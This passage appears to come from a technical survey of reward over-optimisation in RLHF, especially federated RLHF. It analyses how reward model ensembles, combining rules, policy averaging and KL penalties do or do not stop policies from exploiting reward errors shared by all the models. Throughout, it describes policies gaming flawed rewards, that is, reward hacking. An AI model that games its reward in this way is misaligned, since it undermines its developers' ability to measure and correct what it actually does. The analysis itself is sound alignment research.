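Suppose a reward model badly overrates one poor answer in a hundred. Best-of-N with 1,000 samples will almost certainly include such an answer, and may well select it. If five reward models have this error rate and their errors are independent, at least three of them will overrate the same answer about once in 100,000 answers, and all five will do so once in ten billion. Among 1,000 samples, the chance of an answer that a majority overrate is about 1%, and the chance of one that all five overrate is about one in ten million.

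A small shared weakness removes most of this protection. If all five models also overrate the same 0.1% of answers, a set of 1,000 samples will include at least one of those answers 63% of the time. No rule for combining the scores can reliably reject such an answer, because its scores look like those of a good one.

### Five reward models trained on the same comparisons

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs a system combines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test ensembles against over-optimisation in RLHF for language models. They compared three rules:

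- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst-case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus w times the variance of the scores, where w sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five score another answer 2.5. The mean rule picks the first answer, by 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score. The worst-case rule picks the second, by 2.5 to 2. The uncertainty-weighted rule with w = 0.5 also picks the second, because the variance of 4 reduces the first answer's reward from 3 to 1.

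The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, all trained on the full dataset. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

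In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models ended with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% more when they were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation in either setting, but the mean rule showed some when labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles also helped with larger reward models and larger datasets, so their benefits added to those of scale.

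Coste and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the gold reward. This claim is too strong, because the condition only ensures that the lowest score is no higher than the gold reward. The gold reward can still fall while training raises the lowest score. For example, if one answer has a gold reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1, and another has a gold reward of 3 and a lowest score of 2, training on the lowest score replaces the better answer with the worse one.

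Separate clients would not reproduce this set-up, in which every model in the ensemble was trained on all the comparisons and estimated the same gold reward. Each client has only a share of the data, so its model is weaker, and the clients' gold rewards may differ.

### Errors that all the models share

Clients will usually build their reward models on the same pretrained language model, which makes their errors more alike. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by comparing ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model.

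The reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed on the answers that optimisation selects. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers to a prompt, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, and they also overrated each other's top-scoring answers. Training a policy against one of the reward models further reduced the agreement between them.

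The largest reward models gave these results for best-of-N on Reddit summaries. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than a summary from the starting policy.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

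When the reward models shared pretraining, the ensemble lost more than half of its benefit. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell during training most often with single reward models, less often with ensembles that shared pretraining, and least often with ensembles that did not. The worst-case rule did worse than the others overall, although cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with the smaller models.

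Some failures persisted even when the reward models in an ensemble had been pretrained differently. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same way beyond their training data, which made their agreement misleading.

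In that study, all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons. Clients' models would be trained on different ones, which should make their errors vary more than changing the random seed does. Federated averaging tends to reduce this variation because it repeatedly resets the clients' models to shared weights.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

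J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges from several model families were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56. At that correlation, 200 judges are worth only 1.8, and adding more can never reach 2.

They also prove that, with Gaussian-like errors, best-of-N overstates the quality of its chosen answer by at most √(2v log N), where v is the error variance of the judges' average score. Averaging four judges that are worth 1.5 independent ones gives the same bound at 512 samples as a single judge gives at 64. With four independent judges, the bound would not reach that level until about 17 million samples. The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because the test used another learned judge as the standard of quality, and random errors in that standard look like errors shared by all four.

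Their proof about disagreement is more important for a server that sees only scores. Each judge's error can be split into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement depends only on the specific parts. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. The server therefore can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, however many judges there are. It needs outside evidence or further assumptions.

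Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about the trained policy. The gap between training on the gold reward and training on a proxy can grow exponentially as the proxy's errors get larger or the KL penalty gets weaker. Adding enough members to an ensemble closes the gap if their errors average out to zero, but it does not remove a bias they share.

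More elaborate rules for combining judges may not help much either. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges, using each rule to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Five judges together did better than one by an average of 2.8 percentage points and overstated quality less. The language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed moderate differences between rules.

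### Merging reward models into one

Running many reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so some methods merge them. *UMM-RM* makes eight copies of a language model's feed-forward layers within one network. One copy is always active, and a routing mechanism chooses among the other seven according to the input. After training on preferences, the method averages the eight copies into one, with a weight of 0.75 on the copy that was always active.

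In the study's PPO runs, an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model led to a gold reward that rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the gold reward also fell after its peak but ended much higher. The versions that activated four or six of the routed copies generally did better than ensembles using the mean, worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, and than WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of several reward models. The result depended on the settings. When the always-active copy had a weight of only 0.1, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell.

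The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an evaluator detects less reward hacking than a language model that wasn't trained on that data, so the remaining over-optimisation may be larger than the curves show. Merging different clients' models also leaves the server with only one score per answer, so it can no longer detect which clients disagree.

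### FedBis and FedBiscuit

Wu and colleagues brought ensembles into federated RLHF with two methods. The simpler one, FedBis, trains a single model called a binary selector, which picks the better of two answers:

1. Each client turns its comparisons into a classification task. Given a prompt and two answers, the selector must output "A" or "B". Every comparison appears in both orders, so position gives nothing away.
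2. Clients train the selector by federated averaging over 500 rounds.
3. The server generates several answers to each of its own prompts, and the selector picks a winner from every pair.
4. The server trains the policy on these artificial comparisons with DPO.

FedBiscuit trains several selectors, each on a group of clients with similar preferences. The selectors share one base model, but each has its own small adapter. Each selector first trains for 50 warm-up rounds with randomly chosen clients, so the selectors become slightly different. The server then sends every selector to every client, and each client reports each selector's error on held-out comparisons. The server clusters clients by the selector that predicts their preferences best. If a cluster is too large, the server moves some of its clients to their next-best selector until the clusters are equal in size. Clients then continue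 training their cluster's selector, and the server regroups them from time to time. Finally, the selectors label each pair of answers by majority vote, so there must be an odd number of selectors.

Wu and colleagues argue that this reduces reward hacking because a policy can hardly satisfy all the selectors without genuinely improving. Under a majority vote, however, an answer needs votes from only two of the three selectors. The selectors also share a base model, which makes them similar to the less effective ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied.

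The results on summaries were mixed. The table gives the percentage of summaries that an automated judge preferred to a human-written one.

| Selector model | Gemma-2B policy: 1 selector | 3 | 5 | LLaMA-2-7B policy: 1 selector | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 86.69 | 78.45 | 73.97 | 89.63 | 83.29 | 82.04 |
| Gemma 2B | 77.34 | 83.81 | 83.12 | 86.22 | 91.32 | 89.93 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 82.56 | 81.90 | 79.31 | 91.87 | 90.84 | 90.54 |

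Before preference training, the Gemma policy won 67.27% and the LLaMA policy 76.79%, so every version improved on its starting point. But using a single selector did best in four of the six comparisons, and using several selectors did better only when they were Gemma models. With 6,553 test posts, the sampling error of each figure is about half a percentage point, so most of the differences are too large to come from the choice of test posts. They could still come from chance differences between training runs.

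Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the data. The people who judged the summaries had met regularly to agree on standards, so the clusters had little disagreement to capture. Another possible reason is that each selector got less training when there were more of them. The total was always 500 rounds, including the warm-up, so each selector received about 167 rounds' worth of client updates when there were three and only 100 when there were five. The steady decline with the Qwen selector is consistent with weaker selectors outweighing the benefit of voting.

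For question answering, the clients had different mixes of topics. The table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own, after a correction for length.

| Prompts used for DPO | Gemma-2B policy: 1 selector | 3 | 5 | LLaMA-2-7B policy: 1 selector | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, two answers each | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 | 5.06 | 5.04 | 5.42 |
| Reddit, four answers each | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.80 | 5.08 | 5.34 | 4.81 |
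| SafeRLHF | 4.58 | 4.03 | 3.85 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.42 |

The untrained policies scored 2.40 and 4.80. Several selectors came out ahead in five of the six comparisons when counting the better result from three or five selectors, but that choice favours FedBiscuit. The margins of error are around 0.3 points, about as large as most of the differences. The evidence that voting helps with question answering is therefore weak.

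The main baseline was FedDPO, in which each client trains its own copy of the policy with DPO and the server averages the copies. It scored 3.28 and 4.98 on question answering, slightly above the untrained policies. On summaries, it lowered the Gemma policy's win rate from 67.27% to 49.03% and left the LLaMA policy almost unchanged at 77.02%. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO works badly when the compared answers look unlike the policy's own. FedBis avoids this because the policy writes the answers that the selector compares. That would explain the difference between the two methods without reward hacking.

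The study does not directly test its claim about reward hacking. It saved the policy after each of three passes through the data and reported the best version, which would hide any later decline. It also does not plot gold reward over the course of training. A direct test would show whether the gold reward falls later, or by less, with three selectors than with one.

### Federated PPO with a judge for each group

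Srewa and colleagues kept the groups' scores separate until the last step. In their first study, from December 2025, each client was a country in a set of international opinion surveys. The policy was given a multiple-choice question and predicted either the share of people who would choose each option or the options' relative popularity. Each country scored this prediction by comparing it with one made for that country by PluralLLM, a small model that uses a few of a country's survey answers to predict how its people would answer a new question. The server then combined the countries' scores into one reward for PPO.

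The follow-up study *APPA* explains that all the countries use the same frozen PluralLLM and that only the example answers differ between them. The judges therefore share all their weights. Different examples can produce different scores, but a flaw in the model may affect every country at once.

The server used the minimum, the mean, the maximum or an alpha rule. The basic alpha rule, from earlier work, combines scores r₁, …, r_N as

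(1/α) · log((e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N).

The combined score approaches the minimum of the clients' scores as α becomes very negative, their mean as α approaches zero, and their maximum as α becomes very large. For scores of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.27 at α = −10 and 0.73 at α = 10.

Srewa and colleagues replaced the single α with a separate weight for each group, which is higher for groups with low past scores. A group with a past score of 0.80 gets about 1.5 times the weight of a group with 0.84, and a group with 0.4 gets more than seven times the weight of one with 0.6. With many groups, the result is roughly proportional to a weighted average of the scores. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server uses the plain mean.

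The first study reports that the adaptive rule served groups more evenly. Its results also provide an unintended test of whether combining judges prevents a bad reward from doing harm. In one set of runs, the policy had to predict the shares, but its reward depended only on whether it ranked the options correctly. Before PPO, the supervised model's predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the groups' targets (higher is better) and a KL divergence of 0.40 (lower is better). Training on ranking rewards reduced the similarity to about 0.70–0.74 and increased the divergence to about 0.48–0.70. With the strictest reward, which required an exact ranking, the proportion of correct rankings rose from 0.23 to almost 0.3.

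So the reward rose while the match to the full distribution became worse than before training. If the full distribution is the gold standard, this is over-optimisation. It occurred under the minimum, mean, maximum and alpha rules, as expected, because all the countries used the same flawed scoring method. The policy could also look perfectly fair while getting worse. Runs with the exact-order reward reached the maximum fairness index of 1.00 on that measure, because the index records only whether groups receive similar scores.

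The conclusion from these runs is tentative, partly because it depends on the measure used. A third measure, the Wasserstein distance, stayed the same or improved. The ranking reward also did not score the accuracy of the shares, so the policy was responding to an incomplete objective, not exploiting an error in a learned reward model. The targets were PluralLLM's predictions, not people's actual answers.

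The printed formulas define the Wasserstein and KL rewards as distances, for which lower is better, so taking the minimum would select the best-served group. Training did reduce these distances, so the code must have reversed the sign, but it is unclear from the description whether it did so before or after combining the scores. *APPA* (April 2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining its rewards so that higher is always better.

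The second study tested the adaptive rule on three small language models and two survey collections, GlobalQA (with countries as clients) and OpinionQA (with US demographic groups as clients). Its main result is that the rule improved on averaging by up to 28% for the worst-served group. The table shows that group's score on the ranking task, where PPO started from the supervised model.

| Surveys and model | Supervised model | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
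|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% comes from the first row, where adaptive weights scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. Gemma scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so adaptive weights improved on the original model by about 6%. Much of their advantage over averaging comes from recovering what supervised fine-tuning had lost.

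The mean rule raised the average score across groups in all six cases, but in three of them the lowest group score ended below the supervised model's lowest. In those three cases, at least one group must have scored lower than it did under the supervised model. For Qwen on OpinionQA, the average rose from 0.366 to 0.424 while the lowest group score fell from 0.239 to 0.210.

Even the minimum rule did not always protect the worst group. For Llama on GlobalQA, both the average score and the lowest group score fell. One reason may be that the rule takes the lowest score for each answer separately, while the table reports the lowest group average over all questions. A group can have the lowest average without having the lowest score on most questions. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this mismatch by using each group's average score.

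These scores use the same predictor as the training reward, and the study reports them only at the end of training. They are good evidence of how a rule divides reward between groups, but they can't show whether any group's gold reward peaked earlier.

### When disagreement is a difference in preference

*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) points out that a single policy may not satisfy clients whose preferences really differ. The problem begins with the rule for combining their reward models, because two clients' models can disagree even when both are right. In an ensemble trained on the same data, by contrast, all the models estimate one gold reward, so disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

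The earlier example of three answers shows how much this matters. Suppose ten clients have reward models that reproduce their gold rewards exactly.

| Answer | Six clients | Three clients | One client | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted, w = 0.5 | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | **6.0** | −6.0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | **2.6** | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2** |

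Each rule picks a different answer, although none of the reward models contains an error. The uncertainty-weighted rule rejects A because clients disagree about it. The variance here measures how much six clients want something that the other four do not. Rejecting A would be sensible if the ten scores were instead estimates of the same quantity.

The worst-case rule picks C, the favourite of a single client. If the starting policy gave each answer equally often, the six clients in the majority had an average gold reward of 5, and training on the worst-case score reduces it to 2. These clients are over-optimised from the first step, even though the rule was designed to prevent this. Training on the mean score does the same to the other four clients, whose gold rewards fall to zero.

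The worst-case rule makes an ensemble cautious because it rejects an answer when any estimate suggests the answer might be bad. Applied to different clients' reward models, the same rule gives each client a veto. That may be appropriate for some matters, such as dangerous medical advice, where most developers would want one client's very low score to prevail. But few would want one client's dislike of bullet points to decide the format for everyone.

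One advantage of averaging over fitting a single pooled reward model is that it picks A, the best answer on average, whereas the pooled model ranked B first. This only works if the clients' scores are on comparable scales, because a client whose scores are twice as spread out has twice the influence on the mean. Comparisons alone do not determine how strongly a client prefers one answer to another.

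Averaging can also favour clients whose rewards are easy to raise. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding up several valid rewards with fixed weights can steer training towards the easiest one. The paper studies different reward criteria, not different people, but the same arithmetic applies to clients. Gaining two points with one client raises the average as much as gaining one point with each of two clients. If the first option is easier to learn, training will tend to find it and neglect the second client.

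The worst-case rule is even more sensitive to scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so one client's scores may all be five points lower than everyone else's. That client would then determine the minimum for nearly every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this problem within an ensemble by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero. Clients could add the same penalty locally, which would approximately align their zeros but not the spread of their scores.

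Small clients' reward models are noisier, and very noisy scores are more often the minimum across clients. Suppose nine clients' reward models have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tenth client's model has errors with a standard deviation of 2. If all ten clients like an answer equally, the tenth client's model gives it the lowest score about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten models were equally noisy. Using the minimum therefore gives the most influence to the least reliable reward model, so a developer who chose it to protect small clients would partly be training the policy on noise.

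A server can't tell from one score per client whether clients disagree because of preference or error, for a reason similar to Afrin and Shihab's argument about shared errors. If a client scores an answer three points below the others, the gap could come from preference, error, or any mixture of the two. To help separate them, each client could train several reward models on resampled versions of its own comparisons and report the average and spread of their scores. If one client's models all score an answer between 2.9 and 3.1, and another's all score it between −1.1 and −0.9, random error is unlikely to explain the gap. It is a likely explanation if the ranges are 0 to 6 and −4 to 2.

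Each client could then subtract a penalty for disagreement among its own reward models before sending its scores to the server. The server would decide separately how to balance clients with different preferences, for example by averaging their scores or by giving more weight to clients it has served badly. The penalty would still miss errors that a client's models share because they have the same base model or because some kind of answer never appears in the client's data. For example, a client whose comparisons never included a very long answer could have five reward models that all overrate length, and the penalty would be small because they agree.

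## Training policies locally and averaging them

A server that combines scores from its clients' reward models still runs the reinforcement learning itself. Alternatively, each client can train a copy of the policy on its own rewards, and the server can average the copies. The risk then depends on how much of each copy's reward hacking remains after averaging.

### How FedRLHF works

FedRLHF, the method that Fan and colleagues designed, applies federated averaging to the policy. Between receiving the global policy and sending back its change in weights, each of the K clients repeats three steps τ times:

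1. Generate answers with its copy of the policy.
2. Collect human feedback on them and compute a reward for each answer.
3. Change the copy's weights slightly to raise the average reward.

The reward of client k is

R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k,

where R_k⁰ is an intrinsic reward that comes with the task, H_k is the client's feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. (Here λ is not the strength of a KL penalty, and the algorithm has no such penalty.)

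### What the two theorems guarantee

Let J be the reward R_k that a policy earns on average over all clients, J* its highest possible value and J₀ its value at the start. Theorem 4.1 states that after T rounds the expected shortfall from J* is at most

(L/μT)(J* − J₀) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ)λH_max.

L limits how quickly the gradients change, G limits their length, σ² is the variance of their sampling noise, and H_max is the largest possible feedback value. The constant μ comes from an assumption that the gradient is small only near the maximum of J. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong for reinforcement learning.

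The first term is the error from stopping after a finite number of rounds. The second is the error from noisy updates, which shrinks as more clients take part. The third is the error from using feedback, and neither more rounds nor more clients reduce it.

This third term makes the guarantee weak. When each task consists of a single answer, feedback adds or subtracts at most λH_max, so a policy that maximises the intrinsic reward alone falls short of J* by at most 2λH_max. If L/μ is at least 2, that policy already meets this guarantee.

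The proof of the second term has a gap. Fan and colleagues assume that the clients' updates are independent with an average of zero, so that products of different clients' updates cancel out. This is reasonable for the sampling noise, but not for the updates as a whole. If every client's reward pushes the policy in the same direction, averaging does not reduce that push. The proof therefore justifies dividing σ² by K, but not dividing G² by K. The products it drops contain whatever the clients' updates have in common, including the exploitation of any error they share.

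Theorem 5.1 concerns personalisation. Let P_k be the KL divergence of client k's locally trained policy from the global policy. The theorem states that

intrinsic reward of the global policy ≥ average intrinsic reward of the local policies − C · average of √P_k,

with C = 2√2(R_max + λH_max)/(1 − γ)². R_max is the largest size of the intrinsic reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which is zero for a single answer. The global policy therefore loses little intrinsic reward if the local policies stay close to it. Once every client's policy is half a nat away, the penalty is at least 2R_max. No two policies can differ by more than that, so the bound no longer says anything.

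Theorem 4.1 concerns the average of the rewards that clients train on, and Theorem 5.1 leaves out the feedback altogether, so neither involves a gold reward. A policy could satisfy Theorem 4.1 perfectly by reaching the highest possible proxy reward, though the gold reward may have started to fall long before that point.

### Two experiments with FedRLHF

In the first experiment, the clients were 10 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. The model predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program simulated feedback by comparing the predictions with the user's actual ratings, with some noise added. Each client trained a local reward model on this feedback. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 62.86% to 77.71%, averaged over five runs. In the last round, the rank correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one client to 0.61 for another.

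The accuracy is close to a gold measure because it is based on the users' own ratings, and it was still rising when training ended. But a model that can only predict a high or a low rating has far less room to exploit a reward than one that writes text. The figures are also not quite consistent, because the global accuracy is supposed to be a weighted average over clients but is higher than the 75.28% reported for the best client.

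The second experiment is closer to RLHF for chatbots. Fan and colleagues divided 50,000 IMDb film reviews among five clients, each of which trained GPT-2 with PPO to write positive reviews. Each client's reward was λ_k times a sentiment score plus (1 − λ_k) times a fluency score based on the text's log-probability. The clients' values of λ_k were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In a single run, average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. It overtook the average reward of a centrally trained policy after about 1,500 samples.

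The evaluation used prompts that the clients had not trained on, but it scored the answers with the training reward. Testing on new prompts can show that a policy has memorised its training prompts, but not that it exploits the reward, because the same errors in the reward raise the score on new prompts too.

All five clients used the same kind of sentiment model, DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, so their reward errors were largely the same. If that model overrates superlatives, every client's policy learns to write them. The clients differed mainly in λ_k, which averaged 0.5. Averaging their updates was therefore roughly equivalent to training one central policy with λ = 0.5, which may be why the federated and central results were so similar.

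For the client with λ_k = 0.9, the sentiment score rose the most while the fluency score fell noticeably, as its reward gave fluency a weight of only 0.1. But if its users cared more about fluency than that weight implies, their gold reward could have fallen while the combined reward rose. Nobody judged the reviews, so we can't tell whether this happened.

### What averaging does to exploited errors

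Write client k's reward as

r_k = g_k + s + e_k,

where g_k is its gold reward, s is an error that all clients' rewards share, and e_k is an error found only in its own. The gradient of the average reward is linear in the reward, so the client's update splits into the same parts: real improvement, exploitation of shared errors, and exploitation of its own errors. For small updates, averaging the weights averages each part separately.

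If the clients' own errors are independent, with mean zero and variance v, their average over K clients has variance v/K. With 100 clients, this average is typically a tenth the size of a single client's own error. The shared error is identical in every update, so averaging does not reduce it.

Averaging also weakens real improvement. It preserves the preferences that all clients share, but shrinks a preference that only one client has to 1/K of its strength, as it does that client's own errors. The server can't tell such a preference from an error using weight changes, just as it couldn't using scores.

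Under idealised conditions, the same reasoning extends to large updates. Let β be the strength of a KL penalty, and suppose each client trains to the best policy for its penalised reward, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r_k/β). If log-probabilities depend linearly on the weights, averaging the weights gives a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the mean of the clients' rewards. This is also the best policy for a server that trains on the average of the clients' scores. Averaging policies therefore offers about the same protection as averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models, and has the same weakness to errors that the reward models share.

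The table gives an invented example. Each part of the reward is an independent Gaussian, and the entries are standard deviations across answers.

| Part of the reward | One client | Average of 10 clients | Average of 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences common to all clients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferences of individual clients | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Errors common to all clients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
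| Errors of individual clients | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| *Correlation with one client's gold reward* | *0.71* | *0.78* | *0.80* |

Averaging more than ten clients does almost nothing further to prevent exploitation, because most of the remaining error is shared. Shared errors account for 20% of the error variance in one client's reward, 71% in the average of 10, and 96% in the average of 100. Averaging can also hurt clients with distinctive preferences. If individual preferences had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, averaging 10 clients would lower the correlation from 0.78 to 0.65.

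In practice, two things weaken the protection that averaging gives against reward errors. A client's reward errors persist from one round to the next, so they do not average out over time as sampling noise does. Weighting clients by their amount of data also weakens the protection when those amounts are unequal, because the variance of the averaged errors is the variance of a single client's errors times the sum of the squared weights. If one of ten clients holds half the data and the others share the rest equally, averaging reduces the variance only as much as it would with 3.6 equally weighted clients.

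Long local training is another problem, because the linear approximation holds only while the copies remain similar. Fan and colleagues prove that a copy's expected squared distance from the global weights is at most η²τ²(G² + σ²), where η is the learning rate and τ is the number of local steps. Doubling the number of local steps therefore doubles the distance a copy may move between averages.

Fine-tuning the averaged policy locally removes the protection. If a client trains it to the optimum on its own reward, with the same penalty strength and the averaged policy as the reference, the result is proportional to π₀ · exp(r̄/β + r_k/β). The client recovers its individual preferences, but its own errors return at full strength and the shared errors count twice. A stronger penalty in this second stage reduces all of these effects together. At 4β, the client's individual preferences and its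 own errors would both return at a quarter of their strength.

### The policy from which KL is measured

In centralised RLHF, the reference for the KL penalty is normally the policy before reinforcement learning, as in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). In federated training, a client receives a new global policy every round and might use that as its reference. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not in total.

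In the example with 10 clients and β = 0.5, the averaged policy has a KL divergence of 2.75 nats from its reference after one round. If the reference stays frozen, further rounds have the same optimum, and the policy remains at 2.75 nats. If each round's global policy becomes the next reference, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(T · r̄/β). Its KL divergence from the original policy is then T² times the one-round value, or about 69 nats after five rounds.

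A developer who checked the divergence after each round would measure 2.75 nats every time. Adding up the five readings gives about 14 nats, which understates the total divergence, because the square roots of the divergences add up when every round moves the policy in the same direction. The example assumes Gaussian scores and training to the optimum in every round, so real drift would probably be slower. The shared errors contribute to this drift in every round, and averaging does not reduce their contribution.

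Fan and colleagues' personalisation score would not detect this either, because it measures how far each client's policy is from the current global policy. If all clients drifted in the same direction, the score would stay near zero.

Evidence from central training supports keeping policies close to a reference policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with PPO on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty also ruled out some good policies far from the reference, but training on a pessimistic reward instead could reach them safely.

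However, moving the reference is not always harmful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference during training led to flatter regions, where small changes in the weights matter less, and that the reward model was more accurate there. A reset might therefore make the score more reliable but also allow more drift. These experiments did not involve averaging separately trained policies, so it is unclear which effect would dominate in a federated system.

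A client can avoid the ambiguity by keeping a frozen copy of the original policy and measuring total KL from it, even if the penalty uses a newer reference. This takes little extra memory when clients train only small adapters, because switching the adapter off restores the original policy. *OpenFedLLM* (2024), which introduced FedDPO, uses the instruction-tuned starting model as the reference in every round.

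### Over-optimisation when clients use DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it may seem safer for clients. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same log-ratios with different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

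For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in √KL fitted them about equally well. With loose penalties, the models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. A client that makes several passes over a small dataset could therefore see its model start to get worse during the first pass.

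The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. Small models also relied more on answer length, which is an easy feature to learn. Correcting for length during training changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but win rate still eventually fell. The problems with small models matter for federated learning because clients with limited hardware are likely to train them.

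Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A, perhaps from two clients who disagree. The average loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its answers equally between A and B can therefore have the same loss as one that almost always gives answer C, which nobody has judged.

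Training the two clients separately does not solve this. If a client's only comparison favours A over B, its loss depends on the relative probabilities of A and B and still does not limit the probability of C. In a small artificial test with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Averaging the clients' policies would help only if they drifted towards different unseen answers, but clients that start from the same model may well drift towards the same ones.

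*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) gave the first convergence analysis of DPO with preference data spread across different users. The bound for the federated version includes a term proportional to κ², the average squared distance between each client's gradient and the mean gradient. With a fixed step size, more rounds cannot remove this term. Jiang and Sarkar's private adapters are meant to reduce it by absorbing the client-specific part of each gradient. In their test, κ² fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200, though they attribute some of the decline to general training progress.

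But κ² does not separate differences in clients' preferences from differences in their reward models' errors. An adapter that learns everything specific to a client also learns to exploit the errors in that client's reward model, and averaging never dilutes this because the adapter stays private. A smaller κ² therefore makes the shared part converge better without making the client's final policy any safer.

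Jiang and Sarkar's main measure, the gradient norm, has a similar limitation. The norm was lower with private adapters than with plain FedDPO, which shows better convergence on the training loss. But a low norm is not evidence of good answers, because a model that has memorised 120 comparisons also has a gradient close to zero.

### FedPDPO: a private reward head for each client

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit reward to federated DPO. Each client has a frozen language model and an adapter. The server averages the clients' adapters, weighting each by the client's amount of data. Each client keeps three other parts private: a small network that adjusts the model's internal features, an output layer that produces words, and a reward head that scores each answer.

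To DPO's difference in log-ratios, Δ_implicit, FedPDPO adds the difference between the two answers' reward-head scores, Δ_explicit, and trains on

Δ = Δ_implicit + w · s · Δ_explicit.

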